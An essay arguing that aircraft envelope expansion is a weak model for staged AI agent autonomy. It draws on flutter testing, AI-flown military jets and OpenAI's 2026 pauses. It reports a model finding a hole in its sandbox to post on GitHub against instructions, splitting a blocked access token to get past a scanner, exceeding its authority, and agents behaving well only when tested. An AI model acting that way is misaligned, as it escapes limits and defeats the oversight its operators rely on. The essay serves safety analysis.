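# Why aircraft envelope expansion is a weak model for staged AI agent autonomy

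## Flight envelopes, staged autonomy and the assumptions that link them

A flight envelope is the range of speed, altitude and load within which flight tests have shown that an aircraft flies safely. Load is the force on the structure, which rises in a hard turn, for example. Envelope expansion is the flight testing that widens this range. A test team starts in the conditions it understands best and moves outward in small steps, using the results of each step to decide whether to take the next. Some writers want to give AI systems more autonomy in the same way, by letting a system do a little on its own, examining the results closely, and then letting it do a bit more. The idea is attractive partly because aviation has so much experience with the method, but it relies on two assumptions that an aircraft meets almost automatically and that may not hold for software that can read its surroundings.

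### How a test team widens an envelope

A flight envelope has several limits. O'Connor summarizes them in *The Right Stuff for AI*: at too high a speed, air pressure can break the structure; at too high an altitude, the air is too thin to fly in; and at too low a speed, the aircraft stalls, meaning that the wings stop producing enough lift. Designers predict these limits before the aircraft flies, and flight tests then establish the demonstrated envelope piece by piece. The limits that ordinary pilots must later respect are based on those tests.

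O'Connor, a former US Air Force flight test engineer, describes testers beginning in the "heart of the envelope", where they trust the design and the modelling most. Taxi tests come even earlier, with the aircraft moving along the ground under its own power, slowly at first and then fast. The first flight is often just a take-off, a short circuit of the airfield and a landing. The US Federal Aviation Administration gives much the same sequence to people who build aeroplanes at home. In its *Amateur-Built Aircraft and Ultralight Flight Testing Handbook* (2023), the chapter on expanding the envelope begins only at hour 11, with stalls, and tests at maximum weight wait until after hour 35. Under the handbook, the builder can finish either by flying a fixed minimum of 25 or 40 hours or by completing and recording a set list of tasks. Time without trouble and particular tests passed are rather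 different kinds of evidence, and the same choice between them comes up with AI.

NASA's X-59, a research jet meant to fly faster than sound with a thump instead of a boom, is a good current example of envelope expansion. Its ground tests ended with medium- and high-speed taxi runs, according to Flying's *NASA's Quiet Supersonic X-59 Nears First Flight*. The first flight, on October 28, 2025, lasted 67 minutes and, as planned, went no faster than 230 mph and no higher than 12,000 feet, according to Wall (2026), in *2nd-ever test flight of NASA's 'quiet' X-59 supersonic jet cut short*. Engineers then removed the engine, the seat, a section of the tail and more than 70 panels to inspect the aircraft. For the second flight, NASA (2026) planned to repeat a condition from the first to check that the aircraft still behaved as expected after that work, and only then to try 260 mph at 20,000 feet.

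Each planned combination of conditions like that one is a test point. NASA (2026) reported that by late May the X-59 had worked up to Mach 0.95 (95 per cent of the speed of sound) at 43,000 feet, and that the team reviewed its progress before attempting supersonic flight. On June 12 the aircraft reached Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet, the condition it was designed for, according to Aviation Week's *NASA X-59 Flies At Mach 1.4 'Mission Conditions'* (2026). An envelope covers a whole area of speeds and altitudes, so reaching that far corner early left most of it untested. Much of the remaining work has gone into the rest of the envelope, including its "low and slow" end, according to dpa-AFX's *NASA's Quiet Supersonic Plane Builds Momentum Through 25th Flight*. The expansion was still going on when dpa-AFX's *Quiet Supersonic Aircraft X-59 Hits A New Top Speed* (2026) appeared, after 38 flights and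 a top speed of Mach 1.53.

The other half of the method is the rule for stopping. *Introduction to Flight Test Engineering*, the NATO manual edited by Stoliker (1995), gives this rule in its chapter on flutter, a vibration that can feed on itself until the structure breaks. The team first flies where analysis predicts no trouble, and engineers compare each result with the prediction. If either of the two responsible engineers sees a significant disagreement, testing halts until someone explains it. The pilot can also stop any series on his own authority. Testing can therefore stop before there is any damage and, on the manual's wording, would stop even if a wing did much better than predicted.

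Later guidance gives more people the authority to stop a test. The Flight Test Safety Committee's *Flight Test Operational Guidance* (2017) obliges team members to call "abort" if they think safety margins are in question. It also recommends "control gate" reviews, at which specialists check results against predictions before the team starts any test that depends on those results.

The X-59's second flight, in March 2026, was a small example of a stopping rule in use. It lasted nine minutes. As the pilot, Jim Less, was climbing towards his first test point, a warning appeared in the cockpit, and in Wall's report Less says that it "required an immediate return to base". About an hour before take-off, a different system had produced a caution, which ranks below a warning, and the flight had gone ahead. Nobody yet knew what had caused the warning, but Less didn't need to know because the procedure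 already specified what to do.

### What an AI agent is, and what can be staged

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a code editor, a browser or a command line (a text window from which a user can run almost any program on a computer). A plain chatbot produces an answer and waits, while an agent works in a loop in which the underlying model receives a goal, produces an action, gets back the result and produces another action. Given a report that a program crashes on Mondays, a coding agent might search the code for anything to do with dates, run the program with a Monday's date, read the error message, change a line and run it again. A person may see only the final change, which is much of the appeal of using an agent and also the reason to care about the steps that led to it.

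Staged autonomy means giving an AI agent longer tasks, more permissions or less supervision in steps. The agent's conduct at each step is supposed to justify the next. At least five things can vary between steps.

Task length is the most obvious dimension of an agent's autonomy. An agent that works for two days takes far more actions between human checks than one that works for two minutes, and an early mistake has longer to spread. Tools and permissions are a separate dimension, ranging from reading files to deleting them or holding the passwords to a company's servers. Humans can also approve every action in advance, approve only the risky ones, or review a sample afterwards.

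The number of copies has no real parallel in a single test aircraft. A developer can run the same model as one agent or as a thousand, so a fault that is rare per task can still occur often. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 tasks, one agent doing one task a day would take about 27 years to produce it, on average, while a thousand agents doing ten tasks a day each would produce it daily. Lastly, access to outside systems ranges from no network connection, through a short list of approved sites, to the open internet.

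Much of this staging can happen before the public sees anything. Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own AI system inside the company, often before or without public release. The company's engineers give the agent real work, which at an AI company includes the code and experiments that produce the next AI system. A developer could therefore be using agents at the higher stages of autonomy while outsiders know only about the lower ones.

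Here is such a ladder for a coding agent. It is an illustration, and the particular durations and numbers are arbitrary.

| Step | What the agent does | Task length | Permissions | Human approval | Copies | Outside access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Suggesting edits | Proposes changes to code that a programmer has open | Minutes | Reads the open files | Every edit | One per programmer | None |
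| 2. Working in a sandbox | Writes and runs code in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the project | An hour or two | Reads and writes inside the sandbox | Before any change leaves the sandbox | A few | A short list of approved sites |
| 3. Changing shared code | Repairs faults and adds features in the code the whole company uses | A working day | Writes to shared code, runs internal tools | Before sensitive changes, otherwise afterwards on a sample | Dozens | Approved outside services |
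| 4. Running research unattended | Plans experiments, writes the code for them, trains and tests new models | Days or weeks | Uses large computing clusters, training code and model weights | On the final results | Hundreds | Open internet |

Model weights, in the last row, are the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model.

At step 1, a bad suggestion has no effect unless a programmer accepts it. At step 2, the agent acts, but a working sandbox contains the consequences. At step 3, the agent's mistakes first affect something other people rely on. By step 4, the people in charge read conclusions but see very little of the work behind them, and the agent may be working on its own successor.

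All five settings loosen together at each step down the table, which is convenient for a business but makes for bad testing. If an agent goes wrong at step 3, the cause could be the longer task, the wider permissions or the lighter supervision, and the ladder alone gives no way to tell which. The ladder also covers only one path through the possible combinations of the five settings, and the X-59 programme suggests how much testing can remain after an aircraft has reached the far corner of its envelope. Someone who took the aviation model seriously would split each step into many test points and change as little as possible between them.

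O'Connor writes about AI in general and doesn't discuss agents specifically, but he recognises part of this difficulty. He warns that an AI's envelope may have more dimensions than an aircraft's, that the same input can produce different outputs, and that the envelope may keep moving if the system goes on learning. He would still have developers define an envelope by limiting where the system may operate, stating what behaviour is acceptable, and building in software controls that enforce both or at least alert someone to a breach. A moving envelope is also a reason to repeat tests. NASA re-flew an old test condition after taking the X-59 apart and reassembling it. Replacing the model inside a step 3 agent with a newer one is a bigger change, so by the same standard the developer ought to go back down the ladder and repeat some of the earlier tests.

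### The shared inference and what it assumes

Both practices rest on one inference: safe conduct at one step is evidence that the next step is safe. How strong the evidence is depends on a question people tend to skip, namely how likely a clean result would have been if the next step were in fact dangerous. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

P(next step unsafe | clean result) = P(clean result | next step unsafe) × P(next step unsafe) ÷ P(clean result)

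Small steps can add up to justified confidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team puts the chance that the next step is unsafe at 10 per cent. Suppose also that an unsafe next step would produce a visible warning sign at the current step four times out of five, and that a safe one would never produce a false alarm. If the team sees no warning sign, the chance falls to about 2 per cent (0.1 × 0.2, divided by 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9). A second clean result, if independent of the first, brings it below half a per cent.

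The first assumption is that the thing under test responds to its conditions and not to being tested. An airframe meets this assumption about as well as anything can, since a wing bends the same way under a given load whether or not engineers are recording. The pilot is a partial exception, because an expert who has rehearsed a manoeuvre and expects trouble may handle a situation that an ordinary pilot would not handle on an ordinary day. O'Connor's advice to test with realistic tasks, and with the human in the control loop, helps with this problem.

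Unlike an aircraft, an agent takes in its surroundings as text, such as the wording of the task, the names of the files and the state of the machine. If those details reveal a test, the agent can behave differently because of them. Evaluation awareness is the ability to tell a test from real use, and current systems have enough of it to make this a practical question. Strategic behaviour goes further and means choosing actions based on how others, including testers, will respond. It doesn't require consciousness. In the example above, suppose an agent that would be dangerous at step 4 reliably behaves well whenever it is tested at step 3. A clean result at step 3 is then certain whether or not the agent is dangerous, so the probability of danger stays at 10 per cent, even after a hundred clean results. I think this is a more serious problem than O'Connor's reservations about complexity, if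 only because more test points can help with complexity.

The second assumption is that a mistaken step mainly harms those who agreed to take it. The inference can be sound without this assumption, but the assumption supports the decision to act on it, because even good evidence is sometimes wrong and somebody is then harmed. In flight testing, the first to be harmed is usually a pilot who knew the risk, along with an employer who accepted it. The Flight Test Safety Committee wants an executive-level board to make the final decision on riskier tests, which amounts to the company formally accepting whatever risk remains. It also says that test organisations carry most of the operational risk for aircraft manufacturers, though it is comparing them with the rest of the company, not with people on the ground. The X-59 programme is stronger evidence because it exposes the public last. NASA plans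 to fly the jet over selected American communities, to learn how residents respond to the noise, only after it has finished both the envelope expansion and a separate phase of acoustic tests.

Aeroplanes can fall on people who agreed to nothing, so even in aviation the risk is not confined to those who accepted it. For the coding agent, the risk to outsiders grows along the ladder. At step 1, a programmer who accepts a bad suggestion mostly harms her own project. At step 4, the agent has an internet connection and hundreds of copies, and a mistake can reach a third party, meaning a person or organisation that takes no part in the test and has not agreed to its risks. A company can accept a risk on its own behalf, but it is much less clear how it could accept one for a third party.

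Four views of the comparison depend on these assumptions. The most favourable, and the closest to O'Connor's, is that the model transfers, so developers should widen an agent's autonomy as testers widen an envelope, with more care over the extra dimensions. Others think the model fails because agents can be strategic, so good conduct at one step would be weak evidence of good conduct at the next. A third group thinks it fails because, whatever the tests show, harm spreads to people who never agreed to the experiment. A fourth would keep the staging but make the tests so hard for agents to distinguish from real use that good conduct counts as evidence again.

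## The case for expanding AI autonomy as test pilots expand a flight envelope

Envelope expansion is the last of three lessons that O'Connor takes from flight testing. The first is to write standards that cover the operator as well as the machine. Engineers spent decades learning what makes an aeroplane hard to fly, and the Pentagon put much of that knowledge into MIL-STD-1797, which recommends values for properties such as control sensitivity. The standard covers the aircraft both on its own and with a pilot flying it, because an aeroplane that is steady by itself can begin to oscillate when a pilot tries to correct it.

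O'Connor hopes that AI developers will share what they learn about failures until someone can turn it into similar standards, with more scrutiny for a medical or military system than for one that picks a dinner recipe. For a coding agent that changes a company's shared code, such a standard would have to cover the programmer who checks samples of its work, because a programmer who sees 99 good changes in a row may stop reading closely and miss a fault in the hundredth.

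The second lesson is to try the system on realistic tasks. O'Connor concedes that testing every use and abuse of an AI is a practically infinite job, but he thinks testers can still try the whole system, from training data to later modifications, in the messy conditions it will meet before expanding its limits. He also points out that showing an aircraft can fly at a limit doesn't mean anyone should routinely fly there. A fighter that can reach Mach 2, for example, seldom needs to. By the same reasoning, one trouble-free week of unattended work by an agent would show that week-long tasks are possible, but not that they should be routine.

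O'Connor admits he can't tell why an AI's possible states are far harder to pin down than an aircraft's. The cause could be the nature of AI, a lack of good instruments, or the youth of the field. His case depends considerably on the answer, because better instruments and more experience would make envelope expansion work better every year, while a difficulty in the nature of AI might never go away. He is optimistic because persistent testing in medicine has produced useful knowledge of the human body, which nobody designed. He also admits that software companies tolerate more risk than flight testers do, because they can fix a program faster than a flawed prototype and because, when he wrote in 2023, AI failures rarely killed anyone.

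### Fixing faults as they appear

In *AI Alignment is the Default*, the economics blogger Nicholas Decker makes a bolder claim for the comparison with aviation. He was responding to AI 2040, a proposal to pause AI development at a high level of capability and use the AI systems of that time to research alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. Decker doubts that the pause would achieve much, because he thinks that alignment research consists of fixing particular faults and that researchers can't fix the faults of a system that doesn't exist yet.

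Decker argues that no grand theory explains why aeroplanes crash. If metal fatigue in an engine brings an aeroplane down, regulators require engine inspections to prevent further crashes from that cause. Engineers also try to prevent crashes before they happen by testing in advance, building in redundancy and watching for deviations. They don't worry about how to stop flying saucers from crashing. If somebody invents one, they will test it and fix what goes wrong, and Decker expects the same to happen with AI.

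He also sees no basic difference between training an AI to write working code and training it not to kill people, so he expects more capable systems to be better behaved too. He expects AI systems to monitor each other, which would let people catch faults without understanding how the systems work. He thinks waiting has a downside as well, because a delay at the leading companies lets others catch up, and they may care less about safety.

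Scott Alexander quoted this argument in 2026 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, and asked Decker, "would this work on you?" He imagines Decker as the slave of demons who are strong but slow and rather dim. They beat him whenever he makes a mistake or tries to escape, and after a while he does neither. The demons take this as proof that their method works. They plan to make millions of copies of him and his friends, give the copies superhuman strength, and deal with any new problems by more beating. Decker can easily see that his obedience is very poor evidence about what millions of strong copies would do, because he obeys out of weakness.

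Alexander argues that training real systems penalises the misconduct people catch, and that nobody knows in detail what the penalty changes inside the system. A child whose parents punish him for stealing cookies might come to respect the rule, or might learn to avoid getting caught. As evidence that AI faults are unlike metal fatigue, Alexander cites the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents cooperated to cheat on a test. He places AI systems somewhere between people and aeroplanes. He also grants that, according to some research, bad habits from one kind of training don't immediately spread to other situations, which slightly supports Decker's side.

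A reader who commented on Decker's post thought both camps expect future AI to behave like present AI, only smarter, but disagree about how present AI behaves. Decker thinks it already avoids doing what it knows its users wouldn't want, and his critics think it doesn't. Better measurements of current systems could settle that disagreement. But the Decker in Alexander's story behaves well for months, and the demons would still reach the wrong answer with perfect measurements of his behaviour. So the two sides also disagree about whether good conduct carries over from one level of power to the next, which every step of staged autonomy assumes.

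### How flutter testing earns the next step

Aircraft testers make the same kind of assumption each time they fly faster, and flutter is a good example of how they justify it. Flutter begins when airflow interacts with a wing's springiness and mass so that each swing adds to the next. *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing* (Kehoe, 1995) reports that it has happened on home-built aircraft at speeds as low as 55 mph.

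The history of flutter partly supports Decker's account, because engineers dealt with many flutter problems as they met them. Kehoe traces the first recorded case to a Handley Page bomber in 1916, whose elevators (the hinged tail surfaces that tip the nose up or down) moved independently of each other. Engineers fixed the problem by joining the elevators with a tube. Faster aircraft later brought new kinds of flutter. Control surfaces buzzed near the speed of sound, in 21 incidents between 1947 and 1956, and at supersonic speeds the skin panels could ripple.

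The testing improved, though, when engineers found a way to predict flutter. In the early years, crews flew a new aircraft to its maximum speed to see what happened. In 1935, von Schlippe tried a safer method in Germany. He shook the aircraft with a rotating off-centre weight, measured how strongly it vibrated, and repeated this at increasing speeds. The vibration should grow steeply as flutter approaches, so he could estimate the dangerous speed from flights below it. This took some theory as well as patching, because he had to know how a structure behaves before it flutters.

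Modern teams mostly track damping, which is how quickly a vibration dies away. At each test point, the team first makes the structure vibrate. Methods include a sharp kick of the rudder by the pilot, small rockets that burn for about a fiftieth of a second, and electronic signals that make the control surfaces oscillate. Sensors record the response and radio it to a control room, where engineers work out the frequency and damping of each mode (a distinct pattern of bending or twisting). They plot damping against speed, extend the trend to the next planned speed, and give the result to the test director, who decides whether to clear that speed. Hashii and Thompson, in *Best Practices for Training the Structures Flight Test Engineer*, suggest that teams also hold group discussions at planned "stop and consider" points, for example after testing to 80 per cent of the design load and before going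 to 100.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A team measures damping of 0.060 at 300 knots, 0.050 at 340 and 0.040 at 380. At a damping of 0.060, each swing is about 69 per cent as large as the one before. At zero the swings never shrink, and below zero they grow, which is flutter. Damping has fallen by 0.010 for every 40 knots, so the line through the three points is:

damping = 0.060 − 0.00025 × (speed in knots − 300)

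The line reaches zero at 540 knots. The team has also decided beforehand to fly at no speed where it expects damping below 0.030.

| Speed (knots) | Damping | Basis | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.060 | Measured | Continue |
| 340 | 0.050 | Measured | Continue |
| 380 | 0.040 | Measured | Continue |
| 420 | 0.030 | Extrapolated | Fly, then stop |
| 460 | 0.020 | Extrapolated | Refuse |
| 540 | 0 | Extrapolated | Flutter expected |

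The floor therefore stops the test at 420 knots, 120 knots short of the predicted flutter speed. Tech Briefs, a magazine about NASA technology, gives 15 per cent as the traditional margin for error. That would put the edge of this envelope at 459 knots, so the invented floor is fairly cautious.

Now suppose that the team flies at 420 knots and measures 0.020 instead of the predicted 0.030. A line through the last two points reaches zero at 460 knots, which would have been the next step. The team would stop because the result did not match its prediction, and moving only 40 knots would have let it find the discrepancy before reaching that speed.

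Kehoe still calls flutter testing hazardous because engineers can't accurately extrapolate damping from lower speeds and have to fly close to flutter before they can detect it, and because a structure can go from stable to unstable within a few knots. *Flight flutter testing using pulse techniques* describes one case in which extrapolation predicted flutter and another in which no valid extrapolation was possible.

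A team can also wrongly judge an aircraft safe because it was not shaken hard enough. Kehoe describes the 1986 tests of a Transavia PL12, in which control pulses and ordinary turbulence produced no flutter. On a later flight, in rough weather, the rudder and tail boom oscillated violently. In a 1950s test, small rockets set off flutter 5 knots below a speed at which rudder kicks had produced none. Von Schlippe's own technique failed fatally in 1938, when a Junkers aircraft fluttered and crashed during tests. The probable causes were poor equipment for shaking the structure and for measuring its response.

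In April 2001 NASA tested the extrapolation itself. Engineers mounted a small wing under an F-15 and made it light and breakable so that flying pieces would not damage the aircraft. They raised the airspeed one test point at a time until the wing fluttered at 460 knots. At each point they used five methods to predict the flutter speed from the data collected so far. Four methods, including the extrapolation of damping trends, used only flight data. The fifth, called the flutterometer, combined flight data with a theoretical model.

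Tech Briefs reported in 2003 that the four data-based methods predicted poorly from the low-speed points and converged on the right answer only as the tests moved to high speed. The flutterometer gave a reasonable worst-case figure immediately but stayed conservative to the end, even with better data. The magazine advised starting with the flutterometer and relying on the data-based methods once the aircraft neared the flutterometer's predicted speed.

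Decker doesn't mention that a run of easy tests without problems was, by itself, a poor guide to where the wing would flutter, and that the useful early warning came from a physical model. Developers of AI agents have plenty of easy tests but nothing much like that model. They could, for example, plot the rate of unauthorised actions against task length and fit a line. But without a theory of how an agent's behaviour changes as tasks get longer, they would have little reason to expect the next point to fall on that line.

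### AI agents that fly aircraft

The US Air Force has come closest to doing what O'Connor proposes for AI, and it has done so in aircraft. In their handbook, *Test and Evaluation of Autonomy for Air Platforms*, Livermore and Leonard (2020) acknowledge that testers can't check in advance everything a complex program might do. One of their answers is run-time assurance, in which a simple, predictable program monitors the flight and, if it detects a problem, switches control from the software under test to a recovery controller. Testers can then fly software that nobody has fully verified, because they rely on the simple program for safety.

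Livermore and Leonard also recommend mixing real aircraft with simulated ones. To test collision avoidance, an AI can fly a real jet towards an aircraft that exists only in its data. It will respond as it would to a real aircraft, with no risk of a mid-air crash. They concede that the line between safe and unsafe is often blurry and that the recovery controller must improve as the tasks get more complicated.

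On July 25, 2023, AI agents flew an XQ-58A Valkyrie, a jet drone, during a three-hour flight in Florida, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL AI agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft*. Eglin Air Force Base's *AI agents pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie* lists the preparation as millions of hours of simulation, ground tests, and ten flights on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that carries a crew while other software flies it.

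Bowers and Thomas, in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, describe the protections on the drone. The agent could control only the roll rate, the throttle and the load on the aircraft. Limiters on the drone's computer clipped any command outside fixed bounds. If the drone left its permitted range of speed or altitude, an automatic cut-off disabled the agent, levelled the aircraft and gave control to a remote pilot. The pilot could also disable the agent at any time. Engineers had trained the agent to stay within the limits, and as a separate backup it would disable itself if it exceeded them, but the outer protections did not depend on either safeguard.

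Before the flight, testers looked for ways this arrangement could fail, assuming the AI could do anything at any time. They found several. The limiters checked the size of each command separately, so they would let through a dangerous combination of commands, or a series that rocked the aircraft harder and harder. The team couldn't easily change the bounds of the automatic cut-off, so it could test the cut-off only by flying right up to the real limits. The remote pilot also had no direct indication of what the agent was doing. Bowers and Thomas concluded that the protections were effective but imperfect, and that test procedures would have to cover some of the gaps.

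A newer kind of limiter might close the first gap. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues tested one on the X-62A (*Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, 2026). The software continually calculates what would happen if the aircraft immediately began a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight. While the backup would keep the aircraft comfortably within its limits, the pilot's commands pass through unchanged. As the margin shrinks, the software blends in more of the backup manoeuvre, and in the extreme case overrides the pilot completely.

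The limiter kept the jet within its load, altitude and position limits in all 14 test scenarios, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. The flights show a safeguard working against someone trying to defeat it, but they are not evidence of how an AI behaves, because the pilot was human.

Aerospace America describes a project called Have Remy, in which AI agents flew the X-62A in the autumn of 2025. Dozens of agents practised dodging missiles in simple simulations. The best moved up through more detailed ones, and at least five went on to fly the aircraft, in about half a dozen flights. The missiles in those flights were simulated. The crew took off by hand, started an agent from a tablet, and took back control once it had dodged the missile, been hit or gone outside the safety limits. One agent turned left by banking right and pushing the nose over, which left the crew floating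 out of their seats. The pilots hadn't expected that, but they didn't need to predict every manoeuvre, because the safety limits applied to the aircraft's motion.

Strict outer limits can also let testers work quickly. The X-62A team changed more than 30,000 lines of flight-critical software within a four-week test window during its programme of AI dogfights against a crewed F-16, according to The Aviationist's *AI Agents in Action* (2024). O'Connor worried that software companies and flight testers have very different attitudes to risk, but their ways of working seem to have been compatible here.

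Envelope expansion suits these agents largely because they fly aircraft. The drone's agent had only three kinds of command, so engineers could limit each one. The main dangers involved quantities such as speed and altitude, which instruments measure regardless of what the agent does. The safety system could return the drone to level flight, a known condition from which a person could take over. The agent's inputs were flight data, and a simulated missile appeared in the same form as a real one would, so the agent had little basis for distinguishing a test from a real engagement. The flights also took place over military ranges.

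A coding agent has few of these features. Its possible commands include any program it can write, and if it deletes half of a company's database, there is no safe state comparable to level flight to which it can return. Yet in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, Bill Gray, chief test pilot at the Air Force Test Pilot School, says that every lesson from the X-62A applies to every task one could give an autonomous system. The lesson about protections that don't depend on the AI probably does carry over. But those protections worked in large part because their limits could be expressed in feet and knots, and a coding agent's limits can't be.

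### Two stops at OpenAI

The best evidence that staging helps with general agents comes from OpenAI, which twice held back a model in 2026 after watching how it behaved. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that can work on its own for very long periods and had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. OpenAI first used the model only inside the company, in a limited and monitored way.

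Staff asked the model to train a small language model in as few steps as possible for a public contest, and told it to post its results only on Slack. The contest's instructions were to post on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and then posted on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at that point. On another task, a scanner detected an access token, which works like a password, and blocked the model. The model split the token in two, disguised the pieces and rejoined them while the program was running.

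OpenAI's tests had missed this behaviour. The company paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to retain its instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and the company judged the missed cases to be low severity. It then restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention in the several weeks before it published its account on July 20.

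This is quite close to envelope expansion as a flight tester would recognise it. OpenAI exposed itself to the new conditions a little at a time, stopped when something went wrong, looked for the cause and went back to a limited setting. The failures also resembled those found in flight testing. Tests that suited short tasks had not revealed the fault, much as gentle pulses did not reveal the flutter in the Transavia. The scanner that checked for a complete token missed a sequence of steps that produced one, and the limiters on the XQ-58A had the same weakness.

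However, OpenAI stopped only after the model had left its sandbox, whereas a good flutter team tries to stop while damping is still falling. By the time the company withdrew the GitHub post, other contestants had seen it, and several used the method in their own entries. This did little harm, but pausing could not make the post private again.

The evidence for the repair is also fairly weak. It comes only from OpenAI, which gives no figure for how much misconduct the safeguards caught. The replay resembles flying an old test point again after a repair. A careful team would do that, but it would still have to fly the new points. Several weeks of renewed use are better evidence, though access was limited.

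OpenAI stopped a second time in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. It did so because internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model and a tendency to go beyond authorised tasks, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on telling users what it had done.

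The new model had become better at finishing complex tasks, but Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that OpenAI would investigate why it had become worse at staying within limits. The two changes may be connected. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported that Jain described a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it from unauthorised behaviour. Persistence had also been the problem with the long-running model earlier in the year. If the changes are connected, one model's good record is weak evidence that a more capable successor will stay within its limits.

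The Astra decision is good evidence that a developer will sometimes accept a commercial cost because of a test result, but weaker evidence of a stopping rule. Jain said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the report behind the news didn't name them, according to The Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor*. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI applied a limit it had set in advance, like the damping floor, or decided after seeing the results. Cancelling a public release also doesn't show how much a company uses the model internally.

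Comparing a model with its predecessor can show that the new model is less safe, but a developer also needs to know whether the predecessor was safe enough. Mint notes that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two older models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulation. OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra.

Both stops also depended on OpenAI being able to see the misconduct. When the long-running model got around the scanner, it explained what it was doing in its comments to the user. The case for staging is strongest for agents that reveal their misconduct this way, and much weaker for an agent that behaves well only during testing.

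## The objection that an agent can act differently when it is tested

A wing's damping is the same whether or not anyone measures it, but an agent may act differently when it is tested. An agent that can tell a test from real use, or that merely suspects a test, can behave well while it thinks it may be in one. Its test record will then look the same as that of an agent that always behaves well.

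Holden Karnofsky's *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, published on Cold Takes, explains the problem by contrasting AI with cars. Car companies crash-test vehicles, and drivers then try the cars in quiet places, where they would probably notice a faulty steering wheel, before anyone drives them in traffic. If a fault still gets through, the usual result is a few accidents, a recall and a design change. Karnofsky wishes AI safety research worked this way. He thinks research on AI capabilities mostly does, since a company can, for example, check how well a system transcribes speech before putting it into a product.

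Safety is different, Karnofsky argues, because good behaviour and the appearance of good behaviour are hard to tell apart in anything intelligent. He calls this the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who won the Tour de France seven times while many of his rivals were caught doping. More than five years after Armstrong's last win, investigators concluded that he had doped throughout his career. If a developer notices its AI systems deceiving people, changes the training and then finds fewer cases, the systems may have become more honest, better at deceiving, or better at judging when they would get caught. Karnofsky thinks this last change could be useful, because a developer that audited real work often enough could make deception too risky in nearly all situations.

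But audits only work while people are in charge. He calls this the King Lear problem. Lear's two elder daughters flatter him while he is deciding how to divide his kingdom, then show their contempt once they have it. Similarly, an AI system might behave well while people control it, and nobody can reliably test what it would do once they no longer did. Staged autonomy repeats Lear's decision on a smaller scale, because people give up some control at each step.

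Karnofsky also borrows an analogy from Ajeya Cotra, another writer on AI risk. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, using only interviews and work trials that the child invents. Some applicants want to help, some want to please and some want to steal. A longer work trial would probably expose the incompetent applicants, but one who plans to steal has a strong reason to work hard until the trial ends.

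### Organisms that recognised their test

*Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) makes a similar argument about regulation. Many proposals would have a developer build an AI system, evaluate it, and then release it or rework it. Korzekwa thinks this is inadequate, partly because behaviour in development and testing does not reliably predict behaviour in use, and his best example of this involves no intelligence.

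Charles Ofria, who studied evolution with simulated organisms, wanted to stop them from evolving to replicate faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his program paused and measured how fast the mutant replicated in a separate test environment. If it was faster than its parent, the program deleted it. Replication rates held steady for a while and then began to rise. Ofria eventually found that every test used the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop replicating when they received them.

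The organisms evolved this behaviour without any plan to fool Ofria. He deleted whatever replicated quickly in the test environment, and some of the survivors replicated quickly everywhere else. Training that penalises only the misconduct people catch could have a similar effect on AI systems. The case also shows how a good flight-testing habit could make tests of AI less reliable. NASA repeated an old test condition with the X-59 because identical conditions make results easy to compare, but identical conditions also allowed Ofria's organisms to recognise the test.

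*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) makes the general point formal. If two agents with different aims produce every possible result with the same probabilities under a given set of tests, no way of scoring the results can tell them apart. Any real set of tests is finite, and an agent may respond to cues that tend to accompany testing. A pass therefore shows only that an agent complies under the test conditions, and an agent that does so could still behave very differently elsewhere.

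Tests can still find faults and show how well an agent copes with known disturbances, and Santos-Grueiro doesn't conclude that they are useless. He separates two reasons why an agent might behave differently outside a test. It may be fragile, meaning that it has learned habits that work only on test-like inputs, or it may be strategic and use the cues to pursue different aims in different settings. The two kinds of agent look identical within the tests but probably call for different responses. A wider variety of tests should help with a fragile agent, because its weak spots don't change while testers look for them, but a strategic agent can respond to the search.

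### A thousand tests and ten thousand uses

A hypothetical example from *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) helps show how much a clean test record is worth. A company worries that its new AI coding assistant will write code with security holes, so it runs 1,000 tests and deploys the assistant only if every test produces secure code. The assistant will then do 10,000 real tasks. Before testing, the company thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the assistant is misaligned. An aligned assistant always writes secure code, while a misaligned one aims to write insecure code in real use. Each piece of insecure code counts as one fault.

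Suppose first that a misaligned assistant has a fixed fault rate of 1 per cent, the same in tests and in use. Its chance of passing all 1,000 tests is:

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004

An aligned assistant is certain to pass, so a clean record cuts the odds of misalignment from even to less than 1 in 20,000. People reason about machine parts in roughly the same way. A part has some fault rate whatever the engineers do, and a long run of successes shows that the rate is low.

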